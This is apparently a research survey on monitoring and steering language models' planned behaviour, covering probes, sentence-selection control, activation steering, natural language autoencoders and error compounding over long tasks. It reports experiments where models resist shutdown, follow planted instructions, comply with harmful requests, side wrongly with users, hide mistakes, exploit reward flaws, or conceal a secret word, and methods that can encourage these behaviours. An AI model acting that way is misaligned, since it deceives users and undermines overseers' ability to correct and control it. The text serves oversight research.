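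In 64% to 91% of cases, the probes correctly predicted whether a behaviour was more likely than not to occur, and their accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Accuracy can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in only 8% of ordinary responses, so always predicting "no" would also score well. The errors in the predicted probabilities are more informative, and averaged roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice behaviours and 0.1 to 0.2 for the others. In every combination, the probes did much better than always predicting the average. Part of the remaining error must come from the target values, which are estimates from 10 or 30 completions.

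Zur and colleagues asked whether such a probe uses anything beyond the meaning of the text. They predicted Llama's distribution of answers from its activations, and then from those of Gemma-2-2B reading the same text. The prediction error, again a Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. The difference suggests that Llama's activations contain information about its next steps that the words do not convey, although Gemma is smaller and may simply represent the text less well.

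A probe cannot predict a result that depends on calculations the model has yet to do. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict final answers on 12 tasks. In one, the model counted how often a digit occurred in a list and reported whether the total was odd or even. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, or chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. On simpler tasks, such as general-knowledge questions, probes could roughly predict the answer from early activations, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching rather than a precise plan. An overseer can therefore expect earlier warning of a general tendency, such as compliance, than of the result of a long calculation.

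The probes of Scalena and colleagues have a related problem with timing. They classified each sentence by whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary guess or its final answer. On mathematics problems, the probes signalled a final answer too early in only 2% to 16% of responses, but the signal usually came some way after the commitment boundary and coincided with it in at most 27% of responses. Stopping the reasoning at this signal shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, but the signal usually comes too late for an overseer who wants to change the answer.

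### Detection features and prediction features

Kortukov and colleagues argue that the usual method for finding a steering vector picks out *detection features*, which indicate that a behaviour is already present in the text. They distinguish these from *prediction features*, which indicate how likely the behaviour is later on. For example, when a model has just begun to consider a harmful request, it may already be likely to comply even though the text shows no compliance yet.

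For comparison, they trained a second linear probe only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour had already occurred, and used it to predict the outcome from earlier sentences. It performed much worse than the first probe at the beginning and in the middle of the reasoning. The gap narrowed in the last third, and the two probes performed about equally well on the final answers.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. However, the second probe was trained on final answers and then applied to reasoning, which is a different kind of text, so unfamiliar input may explain some of its errors instead. The researchers also did not edit the prediction features to see whether the behaviour changed. The features are good candidates for planned states, but they have not passed the causal tests that some rhyme representations have.

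A probe can also predict the next answer a model will mention rather than the one it will finally give. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a test on Qwen3.5-4B just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. One probe identified the upcoming candidate with 97% accuracy. A probe of the same design, trained on the final answer, reached only 22%, close to the 19% expected from guessing. In another experiment, on Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, the final answer was easier to predict than the next mention. The model, task and type of probe all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Kortukov and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training on resampled outcomes at every sentence instead of only where the answer is about to appear.

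### Choosing sentences with a probe

Kortukov and colleagues use their probes to control generation without editing any activations. Their algorithm, Future Probe Controlled Generation, works one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
2. The algorithm runs each candidate through the model and records the activation at its end.
3. A probe converts each activation into a predicted probability of the behaviour.
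4. The algorithm keeps the candidate with the lowest probability, or the highest if the aim is to encourage the behaviour, and adds it to the response.

These steps repeat until the response is complete. If three candidates scored 0.62, 0.55 and 0.31, an overseer trying to prevent the behaviour would keep the third. To score the candidates, the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which was slightly more accurate. The model writes every candidate itself, so the method shares the advantage that Macar and colleagues found resampled sentences have over handwritten ones.

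The table shows the percentage of responses with each behaviour when the algorithm discouraged it, was switched off, or encouraged it.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate reward | 5 / 46 / 89 | 4 / 26 / 77 | 10 / 24 / 60 | 3 / 18 / 69 |
| Seeking wealth | 15 / 43 / 81 | 5 / 13 / 39 | 6 / 8 / 25 | 4 / 13 / 32 |
| Resisting shutdown | 23 / 47 / 78 | 33 / 50 / 70 | 35 / 52 / 63 | 20 / 41 / 70 |
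| Complying with a harmful request | 29 / 70 / 90 | 36 / 48 / 72 | 3 / 16 / 43 | 32 / 52 / 66 |
| Following a planted instruction | 28 / 62 / 82 | 73 / 79 / 88 | 58 / 85 / 94 | 78 / 86 / 93 |
| Siding wrongly with the user | 14 / 70 / 94 | 33 / 70 / 88 | 43 / 59 / 87 | 40 / 66 / 88 |

The algorithm moved every behaviour in the intended direction in every model, but some changed too little for it to serve as a safeguard. QwQ-32B still followed 78% of planted instructions when the algorithm was used to discourage this. The algorithm can only choose among the ten candidate sentences the model generates, so it has little effect if they all lead to the same outcome.

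### Comparison with activation steering

The researchers compared their algorithm with a standard steering vector built from final answers with and without the behaviour. They added this vector at every generated token, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, where 1 corresponded to the average length of an activation vector.

They measured damage by counting malformed outputs, meaning responses from which they could not extract an answer in the required format. In 45 of 48 settings, at most 3% of their algorithm's outputs were malformed. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b steered towards wealth (18%) and the DeepSeek model steered towards and away from siding with the user (15% and 8%). Activation steering produced considerably more malformed outputs at high strengths, so they compared the methods only at strengths that added less than 10%.

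Within that limit, the main text reports that the algorithm had a stronger effect than activation steering on the DeepSeek model for three behaviours: immediate reward, shutdown and planted instructions. It reports similar effects for wealth, and a slightly stronger effect from activation steering for harmful requests and siding with the user. The appendix, however, reports an advantage for the algorithm on all six, so it is unclear which method did better on the last three.

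Activation steering and sentence selection differed more clearly in text quality. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a rise can indicate unnatural writing. Across 12 settings (six behaviours, each steered in two directions), activation steering raised the DeepSeek model's perplexity in 9, while sentence selection raised it in only 1. This is partly because sentence selection chooses from the model's normal output.

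Activation steering worked better than sentence selection for three of the six behaviours in gpt-oss-20b and for most behaviours in QwQ-32B, but only for resisting shutdown in Qwen3-14B. It failed completely in some cases where sentence selection still worked. In gpt-oss-20b, it ruined almost all outputs for wealth seeking, harmful requests and planted instructions, and in QwQ-32B it had no useful effect on resisting shutdown.

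Sentence selection uses prediction features to choose among texts, whereas the steering vector uses detection features to change activations. Because the two methods differ in both features and type of intervention, the results cannot show whether an activation edit based on prediction features would work better than an ordinary steering vector. Testing steering strengths at smaller intervals might also have revealed a better compromise between effect and damage.

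Sentence selection takes longer than activation steering because the model writes ten sentences for each one it keeps. A run of 100 prompts on the DeepSeek model took 2 to 32 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 2 to 20 hours for activation steering, and the longest run on any model took 50 hours. Sampling fewer candidates reduces both the computing time and the effect, but choosing between two per sentence still changed behaviour noticeably. Kortukov and colleagues suggest varying the number of candidates during generation, which would let an overseer sample more where the outcome is still uncertain and fewer once it is settled.

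## Building an edit to a planned state

An overseer who selects among sampled sentences can only use sentences the model generates, but an activation edit can push the model towards content it would otherwise rarely write, such as a couplet about a carrot that ends in "mouse" instead of "rabbit". To build such an edit, the overseer has to choose a direction to move the activation in, a strength, and a rule for applying the two.

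### Directions from examples and features

To isolate a planned state with a difference of means, the overseer needs examples that differ in what the model is about to write but not in what it has already read. Such examples are hard to construct. For instance, the rhyme vectors of Maar and colleagues mix the rhyme the model has read with the rhyme it plans, because both belong to the same rhyme family.

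A difference of means also ignores how widely the activations scatter around each mean. Logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the two sets of examples, can account for this scatter. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions from the two methods using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average similarity was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty in Qwen, where the two sets overlapped more, it was only 0.80.

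A sparse autoencoder offers a more specific direction if one of its features represents the planned word. Suppose the feature has direction d and current value a. Adding (c − a)d to the activation sets the value to c, so c = 0 removes the word from the plan and a large c inserts it. This requires no contrasting examples, but the autoencoder must contain the right feature. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated a version of Claude trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Their sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but they found none for the motive behind those habits. An autoencoder could similarly lack a feature for the planned argument of a paragraph.

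### Directions from an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method that lets an overseer describe the change in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training takes four steps:

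1. The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the last token's activation at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" there.
2. They fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.
3. The verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from its description alone.
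4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor also learns from its errors.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times. To get an activation into the verbalizer, the researchers put it in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. The reconstructor reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its last activation into the estimate ĥ. They measure accuracy by the fraction of variance explained:

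FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always returns that average and 1 if it is always exactly right. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than two smaller Claude models. The rebuilt activations therefore miss 20% to 40% of the variance, which could include some of the plan.

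To test whether the descriptions captured a plan, the researchers returned to the carrot couplet. At the line break, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor R and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

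h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The second formula makes the edit α times as long as the original activation. The researchers applied it only at the line break and the layer on which they had trained the NLA. In one example, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse" instead of ending the line with "rabbit".

At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. Fewer than 80% of the completions ended in either word, and the researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some outputs were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither new ending rhymes with "grab it", so the edit inserted new content but broke the couplet's rhyme. The edit was also large, at least half the length of the activation vector.

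Subtracting one reconstruction from the other probably helps, because any error they share cancels out. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6's behaviour did not change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the Opus edit may have failed because it acted at the wrong layer, because the plan is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

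The word "mouse" appeared in the edited description, so the vector may simply have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single prompt token and added the resulting vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, although the edit named no number. The behaviour itself changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

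### Doubts about the explanations

A description can be false and still get a high reconstruction score. In a robustness study of NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions for the first step of training, then trained the NLA as usual. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained from ordinary descriptions. Another Claude model checked the claims against the original texts and rated 0.7% of them as accurate, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA. Reinforcement learning had lowered the ordinary NLA's accuracy from 21% to that 7.6%.

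One likely reason is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about that word scored 0.67. So a high score may depend mostly on what the model has just read, but an overseer wants to change what it will write next.

The study used a small, older model and limited training data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did better, with about 64% of its claims about themes accurate, but only 24% of its claims about details. Training also removed plainly useless material. When the initial descriptions all ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. The researchers did not try to steer the model with the falsely trained NLA, so edits made with it might have worked despite the false descriptions.

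*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The reconstructor's activation comes from a model that has read a description inside a fixed prompt, not from a model in the state described. Reading that a text will end in "mouse" may produce a different activation from planning to write "mouse". The learned map is meant to correct for this difference, but the 50% success rate suggests it does so imperfectly.

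There is also evidence that NLAs can describe differences between activations, and the edit is such a difference. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models trained to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original models' activations from those of the trained models, and had an NLA describe the result. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

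Anthropic recommends reading NLA descriptions for their themes and checking the findings by other methods. The "mouse" edit fits this advice because it changed every mention of the rabbit instead of relying on one claim. An overseer can best check an edit by seeing whether it changes the generated text as intended and leaves the rest intact.

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so an overseer could use one to read the activations at a few paragraph breaks, but not at every token of a long report. *VERS* (2026) avoids generating explanations during mathematical reasoning by building one fixed direction in advance from edited explanations.

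### Fixed, projected and mirrored edits

Once the overseer has a direction, the simplest rule is to add the same vector every time. This can push an activation too far if it already represents the desired content. Herbster and colleagues compared this rule with two others that measure the activation first.

Let u be the chosen direction, scaled to length 1. The projection ρ = h · u shows how far the activation lies along it. Logistic regression supplies a boundary m between undesired and desired activations. The rules are:

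- **Fixed addition:** h′ = h + αv, where v points along u and is as long as the distance between the two groups' average projections.
- **Projection to a target:** if ρ < m, then h′ = h + (s − ρ)u. Otherwise the activation stays as it is.
- **Mirroring:** if ρ < m, then h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u. Otherwise the activation stays as it is.

The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the desired group's projections. The strength α therefore means something different in each rule, so its values can't be compared across rules.

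For a two-dimensional example, let u = (1, 0). Suppose projections onto u average 0 for undesired activations and 4 for desired ones, with the boundary at 2. Then v = (4, 0). The table uses α = 1 for fixed addition and mirroring, and α = 0 for the target rule, which puts the target at 4.

| Original activation | Fixed addition | Projection to target | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3), far below the boundary | (3, 3) | (4, 3) | (5, 3) |
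| (1.5, 3), just below it | (5.5, 3) | (4, 3) | (2.5, 3) |
| (5, 3), above it | (9, 3) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |

Fixed addition moves the third activation, which needed no correction, to 9, far beyond the desired average. The target rule gives both undesired activations the same projection. Mirroring barely moves the second activation but moves the first well past the boundary. The second coordinate, which stands for everything else the activation represents, stays at 3 in every case.

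In control terms, fixed addition is open loop. The other two rules are closed loop, but only for a single activation, so they do not check whether the text that follows has improved.

### Effects on behaviour and coherence

Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on open-ended answers. In one set of scenarios, a model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the system prompt told it to hide the mistake from the user. In another, the prompt told it to be dismissive towards people in distress. The researchers steered the model towards honesty or compassion, and a second language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for that trait and for coherence.

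The table shows trait and coherence scores for Llama-3.3-70B. The first two rows are unsteered. In the others, the researchers edited every token, including those in the prompt.

| Condition | Honesty / coherence | Compassion / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 |
| Malicious system prompt | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 |
| Fixed addition | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 |
| Projection to target | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 |
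| Mirroring | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 |

All three rules restored much of the lost behaviour, and fixed addition did about as well as the target rule on the trait itself. These results come from the best settings found in a search over layers and strengths, so an overseer who cannot run such a search should expect lower scores.

The results were weaker when the researchers edited only the generated tokens. Compassion reached 62 under every rule, and honesty reached only 38 to 42. The unedited prompt still contained the malicious instruction, which the model could attend to while writing. Correcting a plan halfway through a document may therefore be less effective when the instructions still favour the old plan.

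The rules differed more in their side effects. Fixed addition lowered scores on three tests of general ability even at its best settings, and it produced the most repetition in longer conversations. Mirroring preserved the test scores best. The target rule reduced Llama's general ability when steering towards honesty, because many activations from ordinary questions fell near or below the honesty boundary and the rule edited them as though they needed correcting. That boundary was fitted to honest and dishonest answers, so it may be meaningless for a question about chemistry.

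Fixed addition also works only in a narrow range of layers and strengths. For compassion it worked best at layer 29, but at high strengths coherence collapsed beyond layer 30. Strengths of 4 or more lengthened the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The other two rules worked over a wider range.

The researchers edited general traits at every token, not a planned state at one line break. An overseer could apply the same rules at a planning point, for example by making no edit if the planned word is already "mouse". This would require a projection that reliably distinguishes the new plan from the old one.

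### Edits that backfire on some inputs

A vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on individual inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how often this happens in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each set, Braun built a difference-of-means vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

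Vectors were more reliable when the differences within individual pairs agreed closely in direction, one of two properties of the training activations that predicted reliability. If two pairs give the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), which is about a third as long as either difference and points in neither direction. In the most reliable sets, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average, compared with more than four times as long in the least reliable sets.

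The other predictor was how well the two groups separated along the steering direction, which Braun measured as

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √[(σ₊² + σ₋²)/2]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. If the groups overlap heavily, any fixed shift will be too large for some activations and too small for others.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven types, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no type was clearly best. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly. The evidence is correlational and comes from single-token answers by an older model, but both measures take little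 compute, so an overseer could use them to reject a vector for a planned state before trying it on a long text.

### Sensitive directions and a correction

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace some failures to a small part of the steering vector. They define a loss L as the negative log probability of a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as the "I" that begins "I can't help with that". They then measure how sharply the loss curves as the steering vector v changes:

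H = ∇²L(v)

This matrix of second derivatives is called a Hessian. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute terms are "sharp" directions, along which a small change in v can have a large effect on the output. The researchers argue that this effect depends on how later layers process each particular input, so it varies erratically. Their correction removes the vector's components along the 15 sharpest directions e₁, …, e₁₅:

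v_clean = v − Σ (eᵢ · v)eᵢ

A small component of a vector can contribute most of the curvature term. For example, let v = (10, 2), with a curvature of 1 along the first axis and 100 along the second. The second component makes up only about 4% of the vector's squared length, but it contributes 100 × 2² = 400 to the curvature term, compared with 1 × 10² = 100 from the first. Removing the second component leaves (10, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to v.

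The real vectors were similar in this respect. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the sharp part made up 1% to 5% of the squared length. The researchers report that steering along this part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer, on 53% to 100% of inputs. But they counted an input as reversed whenever the undesired token was more probable than the desired one, which could also happen without steering. Random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, so the lower rates for the sharp part are weak evidence of reversal.

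The tests on generated text are more convincing. The corrected vector did better than the standard one in all 25 conditions, which covered positive sentiment, correcting users' misconceptions and refusing harmful requests. The table shows refusal rates across the tested layers.

| Model | Unsteered | Standard vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

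The standard vector was supposed to strengthen refusal but weakened it. In the four refusal conditions where the researchers tried reversing its sign, the corrected vector still did 23 to 38 percentage points better than the reversed one. On Qwen, the standard vector also moved the model's next-token probabilities further from normal as the text grew, and the correction slowed this drift.

The size of the benefit varies widely with the set-up. In a separate comparison at one of the same Qwen layers, the standard vector already produced 92% refusal, and the correction raised this to 100%. Improvements in correcting misconceptions were sometimes only about one point on a 100-point scale. Removing 25 directions instead of 5 made the result worse on Llama. The correction also makes a reversed vector more effective at weakening refusal. It raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen failed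 to refuse from 68% to 80%.

The calculation takes less than two minutes per layer on one GPU and adds no computation during generation. Applying it to a planned state would require a different loss, because the planned word comes several tokens after the edit and the model samples other words in between. Azizi and colleagues measured curvature only for the first generated token, so a direction that is safe by their measure could still have erratic effects on a word at the end of the line.

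## How far one edit carries and when errors compound

An edit can put the right word at the end of a line and still make no difference to the next paragraph. How long its effect lasts depends on whether the model tends to return to its earlier course after a deviation, carry the deviation along unchanged, or build on it.

### A toy model

A toy model makes these cases easy to compare. Let e(k) be the deviation from the desired course after sentence k, and suppose that

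e(k + 1) = a e(k) + w

*a* is the share of a deviation that survives each sentence, and *w* is a constant disturbance, such as an instruction in the prompt that keeps steering the text in the wrong direction. The model is only an illustration, because it uses one number for what Amo Alonso and Pavone treat as a whole growing text, and because *a* would change from sentence to sentence in real writing.

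With no disturbance (w = 0), a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.12 after 20 sentences if a = 0.9, but grows to 2.65 if a = 1.05. The table shows results with a disturbance of 0.1 and an edit that removes the whole deviation at the start.

| a | Deviation of 1, w = 0 | Deviation of 1, w = 0.1 | Deviation edited to 0, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.05 | 2.65 | 5.96 | 3.31 |

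The last two columns differ by 0.12, 1 and 2.65, which are the values in the first column of results. The benefit of an edit after k sentences is aᵏ times its original size whatever the disturbance, so corrections fade as fast as mistakes do. With a = 0.9, the edited text is almost back to its old deviation after 20 sentences, and the overseer would have to measure and edit again. With a = 1.05, an early edit prevents more and more damage, but the text still drifts away from the target.

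A number that the model copies from line to line behaves like a = 1. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process records one at a time and number each answer. Just after step 100, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still too high by 10 after another 16 to 20 steps. When each later message began with the correct previous number, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps, as if a were close to 0. Serval repeated the reminder at every step, so the experiment does not show that one reminder would be enough.

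When the question and instructions keep drawing the model back to its subject, the effect of an edit fades, much as it does when a is below 1. The handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted to discourage blackmail often lost their effect like this. When later sentences elaborate on a mistake, the error grows, much as it does when a is above 1. For example, an answer might name the wrong actress and go on to describe her career.

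### Edits that stop early or fade out

Zhu and Zhu measured how much control remains if steering stops almost immediately. They steered either the last token of the prompt alone or five tokens starting there, and compared the results with steering throughout the answer. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on five behaviours: refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Short steering often kept much of the control and damaged general ability less, although steering throughout the answer gave stronger control in some settings.

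The answer formats provide the clearest evidence that an edit's effect persists, because the model has to work through the whole problem before the format matters. One format put the answer in a box, which models tend to do by default, and the other required plain text. Steering produced plain text more reliably than a written instruction did, perhaps because plain text goes against that tendency.

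A single strong edit can partly replace many weak ones. If steering at strength λ covers several positions, Zhu and Zhu estimate that an edit at just one of them has a similar effect on an attention head when its strength is

β = λ × (attention to all the steered positions) / (attention to the chosen position)

If 128 tokens steered at strength 0.1 together receive 40% of a head's attention, and the last prompt token receives 5%, a single edit to that last token needs a strength of 0.1 × 40 / 5 = 0.8 to match their effect on the head's output. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by this formula came closest to reproducing that output. The formula does not guarantee the same text, because repeated edits also change the states that later edits act on.

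Instead of stopping abruptly, an overseer can reduce the strength gradually. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, used

α(t) = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts generated tokens from zero, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second and below 1 at the ninth. Xie's settings for mathematics also reduced the strength to 1 after about eight or nine steps. Such large values are possible because Xie typically rescaled each edited activation to its original length.

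On school mathematics problems, constant steering along a sparse-autoencoder feature for reasoning often made Gemma-2 models repeat a single word, such as "Since". When the steering strength decayed instead, the same feature produced step-by-step solutions and outperformed a difference-of-means vector. The edit only had to start a worked solution, since each step then led to the next. Xie kept the strength constant for tasks such as writing entirely in lower case, so the experiments do not show whether a fading edit can maintain a property that every word must have.

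An edit's influence can also disappear quickly. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), the effects of steering at the end of the prompt lasted about 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin tried seven kinds of direction to make the model answer correctly more often, including a probe's weights, the difference between mean activations for successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained adapters. The edits changed the text, but none consistently improved accuracy.

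One adapter, for example, earned higher rewards during training but succeeded on only 48% of 48 samples from new tasks, compared with 46% for a random direction and 44% without steering. Each result is about one answer from the next. Kirin used small test sets, and suggests that its weak edits may not have been strong enough to help.

Refusal and formatting are also easier to steer than correctness. A model that has begun to refuse can keep refusing, whereas a correct solution usually requires every later step to be right.

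### The compounding argument

The arithmetic for a guarantee that has to hold at every token also applies to the steps of a task: 100 independent steps at 99% reliability have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of all succeeding. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete without error with probability s:

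H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is the reliability of one step. For s = 0.5, H is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%. The same arithmetic can therefore support pessimism about long tasks or optimism about small improvements in reliability.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption has to hold. Suppose nine texts in ten contain no difficult steps, while each step of the tenth has a 10% chance of error. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of the texts contain no mistakes.

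The chance of recovering from an error also matters. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of knocking the text off course, and text that is off course has a 20% chance of returning at each step. After 100 steps, the text has about a 95% chance of being on course and a 37% chance of never having left it. For the tone or subject of a report, the 95% figure is usually the relevant one. In a proof, however, the model also has to repair whatever it built on the mistake.

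Measurements of long tasks suggest that collapse is not inevitable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, report models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On mostly software tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

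These horizons depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the low end, a 27-hour horizon would still be almost 12 hours.

If each minute of human work were one independent step, 99% reliability would give less than one success in ten million attempts at a 27-hour task. To succeed half the time, a model would need to be about 99.96% reliable at each step or able to recover from mistakes. Time horizons do not show which of these explains a model's success. A model writing software can also run its code and see the error messages, but it has no such check on the argument of a long report.

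### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and most models had near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake.

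To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each addition separately, so an old error in the total did not count as a new one. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate. Like smaller models, they made more new errors when the history contained more errors.

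Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues the pattern of earlier mistakes. An overseer's edit may therefore have to counteract the wrong sentences for as long as they remain in the context. Removing earlier turns reduced the problem, but asking models to check their answers did not fully solve it.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right result instead of continuing the pattern. They also worked out each turn without access to their reasoning from earlier turns, which could also explain the result. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

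Serval's 2026 experiments show that different parts of the same task can fail in different ways. Over 400 steps, Qwen3-8B had to number records, add pairs of numbers and recognise records it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but its rate of first errors in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

When Serval inserted irrelevant text into the prompt before every step, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions showed no clear change. Inserting a list of the records already seen, meant to help with recognition, also disrupted the numbering in every run. An overseer who checks only the property they are trying to improve could miss such damage.

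In more realistic work, an old mistake can cause failures without making new mistakes more likely. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classified failures in multi-turn data analysis. Depending on the model, between 52% and 69% came from problems specific to long tasks. In the largest group, the model's work on the turn was correct but relied on a wrong earlier result. These failures resemble Serval's altered count more than self-conditioning. To prevent them, an overseer would have to correct the earlier result, because the later reasoning is already sound.

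### Learning from one's own mistakes

Self-conditioning resembles an older problem called exposure bias. During ordinary training, a language model predicts the next token of a text that someone else wrote. When it generates text, it continues from its own words, including mistakes that may be rare in its training data.

Researchers have analysed the same problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it follows the expert's path, and may get everything wrong after its first mistake. In a task of T steps, a mistake at step t can then cost T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the expected costs gives at most

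ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

A 2010 bound by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, εT², also grows with the square of the number of steps, T. If the error rate per step, ε, is 0.001, the bound allows up to 10 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and up to 40 in a task of 200.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this with an algorithm called DAgger, which collects corrections for the situations that the program itself reaches:

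1. The program attempts the task, and the researchers record the situations it reaches.
2. The expert gives the right action for each situation.
3. The researchers add these examples to the training data and train the program again.

After enough rounds of this procedure, the extra cost over a run of T steps is at most about uTε, plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate in situations the program reaches by itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the main term is 0.5 for 100 steps and 1 for 200.

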